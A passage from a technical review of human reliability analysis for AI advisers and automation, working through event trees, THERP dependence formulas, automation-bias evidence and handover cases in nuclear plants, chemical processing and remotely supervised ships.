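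### Would better assumptions have been enough?

An engineer could object that none of this requires a joint analysis. Boeing could have kept its separate analysis and given no credit for the pilots' response. The hazard would then have been classified as catastrophic, and the designers would have had to prevent a single faulty sensor from causing it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommends that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

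This objection is largely right for MCAS. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service, and both are design issues. The two sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on Flight 302, so a simple comparison between them could have blocked MCAS on all three flights. The pilots would still have had the stick shaker and the false readings, but the stabiliser would have stayed where they had set it.

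Changing the pilots' instructions was less effective. After the first accident, the FAA ordered a revised procedure that told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there. The crew of Flight 302 set the switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and flying too fast for them to correct the trim by hand.

The objection is weaker as a general rule, because analysts can't always assume that people will fail. Nuclear PRAs rely on operators to start back-up equipment, and a model in which they always failed would greatly overstate the risk. It would also give the same result for a clear control room display and a misleading one.

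An analyst who credits people with responding to a fault has to base that assumption on the situation the fault creates. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments consider the effect of all possible alerts on the pilots' response. Doing so means tracing the false reading through the displays, the stick shaker and the controls, and then finding out what crews do. This work is a joint analysis, even if its result goes into the risk model as a single number and could pass for a better assumption within a separate analysis.

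A small experiment could have revealed dependence this strong, though it could not have shown that the human error probability was low. If ordinary crews failed with probability 0.3 when they faced the complete fault, the chance of ten crews all succeeding in a realistic simulator would be 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. Showing that crews fail less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

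## An AI adviser for control room operators

During a disturbance, an AI adviser suggests a diagnosis, such as a leak in a particular pipe, and the crew decides what to do. MCAS moved the stabiliser itself, but an adviser's error harms the plant only through what the crew does next. The analyst therefore cannot determine where the adviser's error rate belongs in a PRA without knowing how crews respond to its advice.

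Designs for such advisers already exist. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has combined its fault-diagnosis program PRO-AID with a large language model. PRO-AID identifies the fault from plant data and physics-based models, and the language model explains it to the operators. A third program limits what the language model can output. Even so, PRO-AID can identify the wrong fault, or the language model can explain the right one badly.

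A team at Tsinghua University gives the AI a larger role in *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026). A neural network reads 33 plant parameters from a reactor simulator and identifies the initiating event. Other programs find the matching procedure, simulate the operator's workload and estimate the human error probability. If the estimated risk is too high, the system requires human approval. The team writes that automatic diagnosis eliminates the errors people make when they diagnose faults by hand. But the network can also misidentify the event. The other programs would then select the wrong procedure, and a low risk estimate for that procedure would mean little.

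### The advice event tree

The event tree for an adviser starts with a disturbance that the crew has to diagnose. It then branches on whether the advice is right and whether the crew follows it. Suppose, for illustration, that the advice is wrong with probability 0.01 and crews follow wrong advice with probability 0.3. Suppose also that crews given right advice still fail with probability 0.002, because they reject it or make some other error, and that an unaided crew fails with probability 0.01.

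| Advice | Crew's response | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it and acts correctly | 0.98802 | Success |
| Right | Rejects it or makes another error | 0.00198 | Failure |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 0.007 | Success |
| Wrong | Follows it | 0.003 | Failure |

The two failure branches add up to 0.00498, or about 0.005, so the adviser halves the unaided crew's failure probability. An analyst who treated the two errors as independent would multiply their rates, 0.01 × 0.01, and get 0.0001, which is about fifty times too low. In the small model from the first section, the accident frequency would fall from 0.000001 to 0.0000005 per year, but multiplying the error rates would give 0.00000001.

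If the other numbers in the tree stay the same, the adviser helps only if its advice is wrong less than about 2.7 percent of the time. If it were right 94 percent of the time, the figure Bye quotes for some AI applications, the team would fail with probability 0.02, twice as often as the crew alone. An adviser that is wrong 1 percent of the time helps if crews follow less than about 80 percent of its wrong advice.

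Two simplifications may make the result look better than it is. The tree assumes that a crew that rejects wrong advice then finds the right diagnosis. If 5 percent of these crews chose another wrong diagnosis, perhaps because they had lost time, the team's failure probability would rise to about 0.0053. The tree also uses one average probability that crews follow wrong advice. Suppose half of the adviser's errors are obvious and half are plausible, and crews follow the obvious ones with probability 0.05 and the plausible ones with probability 0.55. The average is 0.3, but an experimenter who staged only obvious errors would measure 0.05 and put the team's failure probability at 0.0025. The AI is likely to be wrong in unusual disturbances, where the crew also has the least experience to judge its advice.

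### The dependence formulas from THERP

HRA already has formulas for dependence between failures, from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the older method that supplied the human error values for BAHAMAS. THERP starts with N, the probability that the second task fails if the first has no effect on it, and replaces it with a higher value set by the level of dependence.

In the example, the first failure is the AI's wrong advice, and N is the unaided crew's failure probability of 0.01. The last column adds the 0.00198 for failures when the advice is right.

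| Dependence | Formula | P(crew fails, given wrong advice) | P(both fail) | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.060 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 | 0.0035 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0120 |

The 0.3 in the event tree lies between moderate and high dependence. The choice of dependence level affects the crew's conditional failure probability far more than the crew's skill does. If a better-trained crew had an N of 0.001, that probability at high dependence would fall only from 0.505 to 0.5005.

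THERP's formulas were designed for human tasks, such as two steps by one operator or a check by a colleague. Analysts choose the level of dependence from features of those tasks, including how close together they are in time and place and whether the same people do both. By these criteria, an adviser and its crew would probably rate high or complete, because the crew decides in the same room just after reading the advice. The criteria do not cover how persuasive the advice is or how often earlier advice was right.

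The formulas also can't represent an adviser that makes a crew better. THERP has matching formulas for success after success, in which the success probability takes the place of N. At high dependence, a crew with right advice succeeds with probability (1 + 0.99) ÷ 2, or 0.995, and so fails with probability 0.005. The team total is then 0.01 × 0.505 + 0.99 × 0.005, or 0.01, exactly the failure probability of the unaided crew. The general result is:

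P(team fails) = (1 − d) × P(crew fails alone) + d × P(AI wrong)

Here d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1 for the five dependence levels. The result is a weighted average of the two error rates, so under the full set of formulas a team can never be more reliable than its better member. The team in the event tree is more reliable than either member because the crew accepts nearly all the right advice and rejects most of the wrong advice. To credit an adviser with an improvement, an analyst needs evidence that crews can tell right advice from wrong, which a dependence level does not provide.

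### A failed sensor that misleads both

Crews find it harder to reject wrong advice when their own instruments seem to confirm it. Suppose a failed sensor causes one in ten of the AI's errors and feeds the control room display as well. Crews then follow the wrong advice with probability 0.9, because the display agrees with it, and follow the AI's other errors with probability 0.3 as before:

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.0056

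If the sensor caused half of the AI's errors, the total would be about 0.008. The failed sensor would also affect an unaided crew, so the crew's figure of 0.01 has to include such cases. Otherwise, the comparison will be biased against the adviser.

The adviser can make a false sensor reading more convincing. The crew sees a display and a diagnosis that agree, and might take them for two pieces of evidence when both come from the same sensor. An interface that lists the readings behind each diagnosis would let the crew check the diagnosis against a different instrument.

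The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports on an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Participants suggested independently verifying an AI tool's data and setting tight boundaries to keep the tool within the conditions it was trained on. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for an AI tool that would justify running a plant closer to its limits. For the failed sensor, the data would have to be checked against a different measurement.

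### How often people follow wrong advice

An experiment could replace the 0.3 more directly than the other numbers, but nobody appears to have measured this value for nuclear crews with modern AI. No empirical data from nuclear evaluations of AI existed as of April 2026, according to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 5* (2026). The older nuclear experiments mostly concern the benefits of advice. In 1991, researchers at the Halden project gave operators a rule-based diagnostic program called DISKET in a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that the operators' diagnoses improved. This supports a lower failure probability when advice is right, but provides no rate for when it is wrong.

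*A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* compared operators who had a diagnosis aid with a control group in a nuclear plant simulation. It described two ways the aid could do harm. Operators might have too little to do if they simply followed it, or too much if they had to understand and check one more system. The aided group did better in at least some conditions.

Nuclear crews tend to follow their written procedures. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) describes a 2014 Halden study in which researchers designed two scenarios where crews had to go beyond the procedures to get the best result. With some exceptions, the crews put strict adherence first. This habit could protect a crew from an AI that contradicts the procedure, but it could also lead the crew to follow an AI that picks the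 wrong procedure and presents it in the usual format.

The most recent figures come from outside the nuclear field. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants first made an identification on their own. Those in the treatment groups then saw a decision-support system's recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and were allowed to change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Such switches happened in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample (143 cases) and 3.9 percent in the other (20 cases).

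With these rates in place of 0.3, the team's failure probability would be between 0.0024 and 0.0029. But if the percentages are shares of all the answers, including those after correct advice, the rate for wrong advice alone is higher. The participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a crew might see the AI's diagnosis before forming its own. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system gives no warning.

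The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took more work and when they viewed AI more favourably. In a control room, checking a diagnosis can mean calling up several trends or sending someone into the plant, so how often operators follow the AI's advice might depend on how long the check takes.

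Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing tasks from their own work, which included all four studies without automation bias. Licensed operators in a realistic simulator might therefore follow wrong advice less often than the general literature suggests.

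Medical research shows why it matters whether an increase in error is relative or absolute. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, a meta-analysis found that faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. This relative increase would raise the crew's error probability from 0.01 to only 0.0126, close to the value if their errors were independent of the adviser's. Misreading it as 26 percentage points would give 0.27. Neither form should be used in a control room model, because unaided judgements in medicine are often much less reliable. *Stuck on Suggestions* also finds the literature divided on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, an important gap for an adviser that crews would use in an emergency.

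Tests with only a good adviser would reveal none of this. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two experiments on a supervisory control task, which examined how an aid's effects depend on its degree of automation and the operator's experience with it. In the first, people with an aid performed better than those who worked by hand. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes research that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers want developers to evaluate the algorithm and its users together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance.

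In a control room, a test of this kind is feasible only for the branch of the tree where the advice is wrong. Analysts could use about 80 independent simulator runs with wrong advice to estimate a follow rate near 0.3 to within 0.1, at 95 percent confidence. For the branch where the advice is right, they would need about 1,500 runs without a failure to show that crews fail less than 0.2 percent of the time. The right-advice branch contributes 0.00198 of the 0.00498 total, so analysts would still need other HRA data or judgement for a large part of the result.

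### Bye's case for unchanged requirements

Bye argues that plants should judge such an adviser by the same requirements as any other technology. His paper responds to a session at an NRC conference in March 2026. The announcement, NRC's *Me, Myself, and AI*, starts from the premise that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". Bye instead wants engineers to define the boundaries first, set requirements for each area according to its risk, and then check whether a particular AI meets them.

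An AI adviser for operators is inside the control loop. The next step is to establish who uses its output and for what. A language model could present several possible causes for the crew to investigate, or a single final diagnosis. A single diagnosis demands more of the model, since the crew has less reason to look for alternatives. Once the use is clear, the developers can verify how they built the system and validate the finished product with its users. Bye holds that these demands, and the three questions about risk, stay the same whatever technology the system uses.

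He then distinguishes trust, the user's willingness to rely on the system, from trustworthiness, how far the system deserves that reliance. Researchers call trust miscalibrated when operators trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. In the event tree, too much trust raises the 0.3, and too little raises the 0.002. Making the AI more accurate does not by itself correct either number.

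Explanations might help. Bye does not expect AI to explain its inner workings, but he thinks it could give the reasons for a conclusion, which would be more useful to an operator. If the adviser warned of a possible leak and gave rising radiation in one steam line as the reason, the crew could check that reading.

Bye accepts that digital control systems and automation can create new failure modes for people, but asks whether AI adds any others. He answers "Maybe not", because he thinks that what matters is the human's role in relation to the technology, however engineers implement it. In his view, analysts can still use most modern HRA methods because these methods start from the human.

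The event tree partly supports Bye. It has the same branches for DISKET, which uses written rules, as for a language model. But crews could follow one adviser more often than another with the same error rate. A language model can produce a fluent but false justification for a wrong diagnosis, and Bye asks whether operators would trust one even when it fails. Existing methods can describe the human failure, "crew acts on a wrong diagnosis", but may not have a suitable probability for it.

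Bye also expects the operators' role to shift from manual control to monitoring and review. He asks whether people can still step in after a long period without action, and whether a generation that has only ever done review will be able to intervene. The regulations call for human oversight, and he wonders if there can be "human oversight without human insight". He proposes deciding on everyone's role at the start of a design, then testing the human-AI team in simulated conditions before it goes into use. He would not allow AI into the control loop without human oversight and control.

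One of his suggestions, which he calls a wild idea, is to give operators good and bad advice in random order so that they stay alert. The example shows how this could do harm in a real disturbance. If 10 percent of the advice were wrong, the team would do better than before only if crews followed less than about 3 percent of the wrong advice, down from 30 percent. In a training simulator, bad advice would do no harm, and crews would get practice in dealing with it. They would otherwise get almost none, because at one disturbance a year, an adviser with an error rate of 0.01 would give wrong advice about once a century.

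### The case for new factors

Michael Hildebrandt works at the same Norwegian institute as Bye but is less confident in the existing methods. Hildebrandt's *Nuclear AI Wiki* (2026) summarises a series of six reports on AI systems for nuclear operations. The fifth report applies three HRA methods to AI-assisted tasks and concludes that all three need extending.

SPAR-H multiplies a standard error probability by performance-influencing factors, and it could include extra multipliers for the AI's reliability and the operator's trust in it. In the event tree, right advice lowers the crew's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.002, a multiplier of 0.2. Wrong advice raises it to 0.3, which takes a multiplier of about 42 with SPAR-H's correction for large products. On average, the adviser halves the failure probability, a multiplier of 0.5. An analyst who entered only this average would get the right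 total for this adviser, but could not tell how the total would change if the adviser's error rate doubled or a failed sensor gave it false readings.

Hildebrandt also objects to how SPAR-H treats dependence. With an adviser, the crew's response depends on both its own earlier action and the AI's recommendation. For example, a crew that has made a wrong diagnosis might keep it with probability 0.8 if the AI agrees and 0.1 if the AI disagrees. SPAR-H would assign the same dependence level to both cases.

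He finds IDHEAS-ECA easier to extend, because it already includes teamwork among its mental functions and an analyst could treat the AI as a member of the team. Analysts use the third method, ATHEANA, to search for error-forcing contexts, circumstances that make a wrong action look right. Wrong advice from an AI can create such a context. Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* (2026) recommends using all three in sequence: ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to work out how the crew would fail in them, and SPAR-H to estimate the probability.

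Like the event tree above, the proposed risk model branches on whether the advice is correct and whether the operator follows it. Nuclear AI Wiki's *NUREG-1792* adds two human failures to the usual list: following incorrect AI advice and overriding correct advice. Hildebrandt also lists the correctness of the recommendation as one of the new performance-influencing factors, so an analyst who used both the branch and the factor would count the same cause twice. His finding that AI reliability and automation bias contribute most of the uncertainty is provisional because all his values are illustrative.

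Some evidence that factors can interact comes from digital control rooms without AI. *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) analysed 59 events reported at Chinese plants from 2021 to 2025. Events with an interface problem, such as a confusing label or layout, were more likely to involve a departure from the procedure (odds ratio 2.35). Xiao, Xia and colleagues propose a combined factor for interface and procedure, because separate factors would miss the interaction.

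The odds ratio of 2.35 can overstate the increase in likelihood. If 40 percent of events without an interface problem involved a departure, it would mean that 61 percent of events with an interface problem did. That share is about one and a half times as large, although Xiao, Xia and colleagues write that the likelihood more than doubles. The data also contain only reported events, so they can't give an error probability per task. Still, they suggest that analysts should be careful about multiplying separate factors for an AI display and for the procedure it recommends.

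Bye and Hildebrandt agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both would keep methods that start from the human, and an analyst could apply such a method to each branch of the tree. They differ on whether the method's existing values fit a crew that faces wrong advice from an AI. Researchers could test this by giving crews the same wrong diagnoses from a conventional support system and from an AI. If crews followed both at similar rates, the result would favour Bye, while clearly different rates would show that the method needs separate values for AI advice.

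### Human supervision in the UK report

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in the UK, commissioned and published *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) by the consultancy NCC Group. The report contains recommendations and research proposals for the regulator, not rules for plants.

NCC Group considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in an AI component alone. A plant should therefore justify the whole "AI-modulated system", which includes the operators, the interface and the procedures. The failures of a fixed AI are systematic in principle, but nobody can list the inputs that cause them, so NCC Group finds it more practical to treat them as random. Doing so gives an analyst some support for a number like the 0.01 in the event tree. NCC Group warns against reading the confidence score that an AI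 attaches to its own answer as a probability, so an analyst can't use that score instead.

The report offers three possible arguments for accepting an AI that will sometimes fail:

- the plant can tolerate the failure, because no output of the AI could cause a hazard
- other equipment or people prevent the failure from causing harm
- the AI removes more risk than it adds

An adviser during a disturbance would have to rely mainly on the second and third. For the third, the event tree gives a failure probability of 0.005 with the adviser and 0.01 without it. UK plants also have to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, so an adviser that halved the failure probability could still be hard to justify if conventional software worked equally well.

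For the second argument, NCC Group counts human supervision as protection only if the operator can see that something is wrong and intervene successfully. The report splits this into steps: suspicion of a problem, detection of the error, explanation, control and correction. The 0.7 probability that a crew rejects wrong advice and recovers could be broken down in the same way. For illustration, the crew might become suspicious with probability 0.9, establish that the advice is wrong with probability 0.85, and find the right action in time with probability 0.92, which gives a product of about 0.7. A designer could then see which step to improve.

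The first step can fail almost completely. NCC Group compares AI failures to illnesses and points out that some, such as a highly plausible wrong answer, have no visible symptoms. If the crew became suspicious of such an answer with probability 0.1, it would recover with probability 0.08 and follow the wrong advice with probability 0.92.

NCC Group says operators rely too much on AI partly because they may assume that it has considered everything they can see, or that it performs equally well on all inputs. Good results on simple cases can lead them to trust it on difficult ones, and its performance can decline as sensors age or the plant changes. Operators can also come to ignore an AI after many false alarms or an early mistake on an easy task. To judge the output, they should in effect be able to do the task themselves. NCC Group also notes that organisations often add a person as a "liability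 sink", to take the blame for errors the person may have no means of detecting.

One arrangement in the report changes the order of the event tree. The AI works alongside the operator and raises an alert only when the two disagree, and NCC Group expects the operator to make the final decision. Suppose the crew's first diagnosis and the AI's are each wrong with probability 0.01, independently. After an alert, a crew that was wrong corrects itself with probability 0.8, and a crew that was right switches to the AI's wrong answer with probability 0.09, the higher rate from *What is Human in Judgment*. If the crew always fails when both are wrong, the total is:

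0.0099 × 0.2 + 0.0099 × 0.09 + 0.0001 = 0.003

This is lower than the 0.005 for a crew that sees the advice first. The advantage depends on the crew's continued effort. NCC Group warns that operators might leave the AI to catch their mistakes and gradually lose their skills. If the crew's own error rate rose to 0.03, the total would be about 0.007. If a failed sensor misled both the crew and the AI, they would agree on the wrong diagnosis and no alert would appear.

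## Chemical plants and remotely supervised ships

The event tree for an AI adviser connects one AI error to one crew response. Analysts in the chemical industry and in shipping have built larger joint models with several automatic functions and several human actions. The models in both industries borrow methods from nuclear power.

### Automation and operators in a chemical plant

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, analyses AI failure and human error together because researchers had usually studied them apart. Wen uses "AI" broadly, for three types of system. Type A is ordinary automation, such as process controllers, alarms and automatic shutdown systems. Type B is controllers that learn from data, which Wen says industry is still testing. Type C would understand and respond to what people do, but does not exist yet. The calculations cover only Type A, so most of the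 "AI failures" in them are faults such as broken sensors, valves and power supplies.

Wen also distinguishes four levels of collaboration:

- level 0, manual control: people control the process themselves
- level 1, assisted cooperation: the automation follows a fixed program, and people monitor it and can step in at any time
- level 2, responsive collaboration: the automation learns from changes in its environment, and people step in only for safety
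- level 3, mutual collaboration: the automation can do every task and interacts correctly with people

Wen places today's plants at level 1, on the way to level 2. At level 1, people usually act after the automation has failed, so an analyst has to estimate human error for the situation the failure creates.

The chemical industry usually uses layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of the safeguards. Wen starts from a process deviation that is certain to occur. The controller fails to correct it with probability 0.01, the operator fails to respond to the alarm with probability 0.1, the automatic safety system fails with probability 0.01, and the operator fails to shut the process down by hand with probability 0.01. The product is 0.0000001. This calculation treats the four safeguards as independent, although one faulty sensor could affect several of them.

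Wen therefore builds a Bayesian network that includes both AI and human failures. It has ten causes of AI failure, including sensors, network communication and "model uncertainty". For human failure, it has 15 performance-influencing factors, such as noise, training and time pressure, with error probabilities from the NRC's IDHEAS data. Wen combines these causes in tables of conditional probabilities based on expert knowledge. In the only table Wen prints, the probability of an error is 0.021 with noise alone, 0.1 with heat alone and 1 with both. If noise and heat acted independently, the probability with both would be about 0.12.

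Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Wen gives each a lower and an upper limit and runs the network twice, once with all the lower limits and once with all the upper ones.

### What the separator case found

Wen's example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if too much flows in. The methods give these results:

| Method | Accident probability in one year |
|---|---|
| Fault tree without human action | 0.000815 |
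| Layer of protection analysis | 0.0000001 |
| Bayesian network, lower limits | 0.00000762 |
| Bayesian network, upper limits | 0.00011 |

The network's results are 76 to 1,100 times the simple product. Because they are still lower than the fault tree's result, Wen concludes that people compensate significantly for AI failure.

This conclusion is unreliable because the fault tree has the wrong inputs. The pressure sensor, for example, has a failure rate of 500 per million hours, so its probability of failing within a year (8,760 hours) is 1 − e^(−4.38), or about 0.987. Wen's table gives 0.0125, which is the probability that the sensor does not fail that year. The other five entries are reversed in the same way, so the component with the highest failure rate, a control valve, gets the lowest failure probability. With the correct values and no repairs, the fault tree would give an accident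 probability close to 1. The figure of 0.000815 therefore cannot serve as a baseline for measuring what the operators contribute.

In the network's results, the plant needs its last safeguard, the manual shutdown, with probability 0.0029 when failure probabilities are set to their lower limits but only 0.0013 when they are set to their upper limits. Higher failure probabilities should make the shutdown necessary more often. Unless Wen's conditional tables explain this, the network or the published results probably contain an error.

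Wen acknowledges that some of the probabilities come from judgement and that the ranges are suitable only for comparisons. The structure is more useful than the numbers because it puts failures of both kinds into one calculation. But a joint analysis most needs to show how different equipment failures affect operator error, and only one conditional table is published, so readers can't check whether a misleading sensor makes an operator's error more likely than a stuck valve does.

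### Concurrent task analysis for ships

Autonomous ships will probably still have operators, who supervise them from a control centre on shore and take over when necessary. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh first studied these operators' tasks and failures in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2018). With Thieme, they then developed the Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) method, which analyses the ship and its operators as one system, and presented it in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2020).

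Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2019) explain the steps in *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*. Analysts first define the scenario, the ship's design and its level of autonomy. They then draw an event sequence diagram, a more flexible kind of event tree that shows what can happen and in what order. A flowchart of questions about the design helps them decide which events to include.

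The next step, the concurrent task analysis, turns each event in the diagram into a task for an agent, which can be a person or an automatic system. The analysts break each task down until every part belongs to only one of three phases (gathering information, deciding or acting) and they can see where one agent depends on another. The phases come from a model of how nuclear crews respond to accidents. H-SIA also applies them to the ship's software, so that human and software tasks have the same level of detail.

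The B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety* lists the types of task that analysts have to mark:

- interface tasks, which supply an input to another agent or need one from it
- parallel tasks, such as monitoring, which continue all the time
- trigger tasks, whose outcome determines whether a later task takes place

The task analysis describes how the agents succeed. In *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy* (2020), Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh add fault trees for how the agents can fail. The trees cover the ship and the operators together and end in basic events, so an analyst can follow a failure from one agent to the other.

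### One handover from ferry to operator

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues applied H-SIA to milliAmpere2, a small passenger ferry, in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024). The Norwegian University of Science and Technology built the ferry to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. It can avoid one boat by itself, but the shore operator has to take over if two or more are on a collision course.

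In the test scenario, the ferry detects a boat 40 metres away and stops to let it pass, which leaves the ferry in the path of a second boat. The operator has either 20 or 60 seconds to take over, with or without a warning. The second boat travels at about 5 knots, so it starts roughly 50 or 150 metres away.

The two agents depend on each other at several points:

| Ferry's task | Operator's task | What one needs from the other |
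|---|---|---|
| Send traffic data | Watch the screens and detect the second boat | The operator needs the data |
| Send a warning, if the design includes one | Notice the warning | The operator needs the warning |
| Switch to manual mode | Press the takeover button | The ferry needs the command |
| Carry out steering commands | Judge the risk, plan a manoeuvre and steer | The ferry needs the commands |

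Suppose one team analyses only the ferry and another only the operator. The ferry team lists failures to detect a boat and failures to stop for it. In this scenario, the ferry detects the first boat and stops correctly. The operator team lists failures to respond to a takeover request, but a ferry without a warning function sends no request. The operator sees the ferry stop and might assume that the ferry has dealt with the situation.

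Both teams miss that a correct stop by the ferry can create a new hazard and make the operator less likely to notice it. The operator team might have listed "misses the second boat", but would have had no reason to connect this error with the correct stop. A concurrent task analysis shows that the operator has to take over and that none of the ferry's tasks triggers the takeover.

A warning helps, but the two agents' combined response time must still be shorter than the time left before the collision. Suppose the ferry's specification allows 8 seconds to confirm the second boat and send a warning, and the operator's allows 15 seconds to respond. If the collision is 20 seconds away, both could stay within their limits and still respond too late, after 23 seconds.

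In a fault tree, this collision happens only if the ferry is in the second boat's path *and* the operator takes over too late or steers badly afterwards. The basic event "ferry does not recognise the second boat" belongs under both conditions, because the ferry then stays in the boat's path and the operator does not get the warning.

### What the ferry experiment measured

Cheng and colleagues tested this handover in a simulator with 32 participants, half of them licensed seafarers and half experienced video gamers. In the easier condition, they supervised one ferry and fewer than ten other boats. In the harder one, they had three ferries and 15 boats. With 60 seconds available, everyone took over in time. With 20 seconds, the shares who did so were:

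| Ferries supervised | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 75% |
| Three | 75% | 0% |

These results can go into a joint calculation. Suppose the ferry recognises the second boat and sends a warning in 90 percent of cases. For an operator with one ferry and 20 seconds, the probability of a late takeover is:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

If the analyst had tested operators only with a working warning, the result would have been zero. With three ferries, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.325.

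There are too few data to estimate probabilities precisely. Available time, workload and warning form eight combinations, so if each participant went through the scenario once, there were four participants per combination on average. Even if all four in a combination took over in time, the true failure probability could be as high as 0.53, at 95 percent confidence.

An operator can also take over in time but do it badly. Cheng and colleagues call a takeover adequate only if the ferry is still at a safe distance from both boats, which they define as the combined length of the two vessels. In their Bayesian network, the probability of an adequate takeover is about 0.69 with 60 seconds available and 0.20 with 20 seconds. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took over, and three ended in one afterwards.

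The network gives a takeover failure probability of 0.31 for operators supervising three ferries. This figure assumes that half the hazards leave operators 20 seconds to respond and half leave 60, because the experimenters weighted the two conditions equally. If only 5 percent of hazards on the canal left 20 seconds, the probability would be about 0.03 (0.05 × 0.625). An analyst therefore needs to know how often each situation occurs as well as how people perform in it.

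The experiment does not cover an important failure, operators who stop paying attention, because Cheng and colleagues required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the warnings. They found no significant difference between seafarers and gamers, but a sample of this size could easily miss one. They leave validation on the real ferry to future work.

### Later applications

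*Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies the method to remotely operated underwater vehicles that inspect subsea installations, and discusses how to develop operating procedures from it. *Deriving human-system safety metrics for heavy-duty automated vehicle applications* (Cosmin-Spanoche, Correa-Jullian and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to choose safety metrics for automated trucks.

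Some of the same researchers have extended performance-influencing factors from people to automation. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) look at driverless cars with remote operators. They compare an operator's attention with how a car allocates its computing resources, and an operator's fatigue with worn or badly calibrated sensors. As the counterpart to an operator's experience, they propose "system maturity", which covers the data the car has encountered, its test results and the conditions it is certified for. An analyst could use these pairs to check that the operator and the car get equal scrutiny, but the factors do not yet have numerical values.

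Other maritime studies combine a task analysis with an existing HRA method. According to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), analysts map each task to a phase of human thinking, look for possible errors and quantify them with methods such as THERP or SPAR-H. These methods use values from nuclear control rooms rather than from the supervision of autonomous ships.

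The ferry results appear to be the only takeover probabilities measured in any of this work, and nobody has validated them in service. So far, concurrent task analysis has mainly produced lists of failures, procedures and safety measures.

### Handover at a reactor

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, argue that the handover between AI and operator is the essential test for higher automation in nuclear plants. They divide automation into five levels. Handover matters at level 3, where the human and the machine share control, and at level 4, where the machine controls the process under constant supervision. They rule out level 5, full autonomy, for nuclear plants.

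The paper cites a 2010 event at the US plant Arkansas Nuclear One that shows how quickly a handover can go wrong. The operators did not properly complete a transfer of control rod operation from automatic to manual, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. That interval falls between the two times in the ferry experiment.

Using systems-theoretic process analysis, the method behind INL's hazard analysis of protection software, Mascherona and colleagues identify unsafe handovers in both directions. For example:

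- the machine requests a takeover too late, when the process is already in a critical phase
- the operator takes over without fully understanding the state of the plant
- the operator gives control to the machine although there are signs that it should not have it
- the machine does not take over when the operator is incapacitated

The ferry experiment tested only the operator taking over from the machine. A reactor model would also have to include control returning to the machine, and the possibility that the operator and the machine each act as if the other were in charge.

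Concurrent task analysis could show how such a handover fails. Suppose an AI controller keeps the water in a tank at a set level while a leak slowly grows. The controller compensates by opening the supply valve further, so the operators see a normal level. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate and hands over to the operators. Both the controller and the operators have done their tasks correctly, but the operators now have a large leak and little time to respond.

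The analysis would show that the operators need the valve position, or a warning based on it, to detect the leak early. Suppose the operators fail with probability 0.01 after an early warning and 0.2 after a late handover. If the early warning works for 95 percent of leaks, their failure probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.02. Without an early warning, it is 0.2. The improvement comes from the information the controller passes on, since its ability to control the level is the same in both cases.

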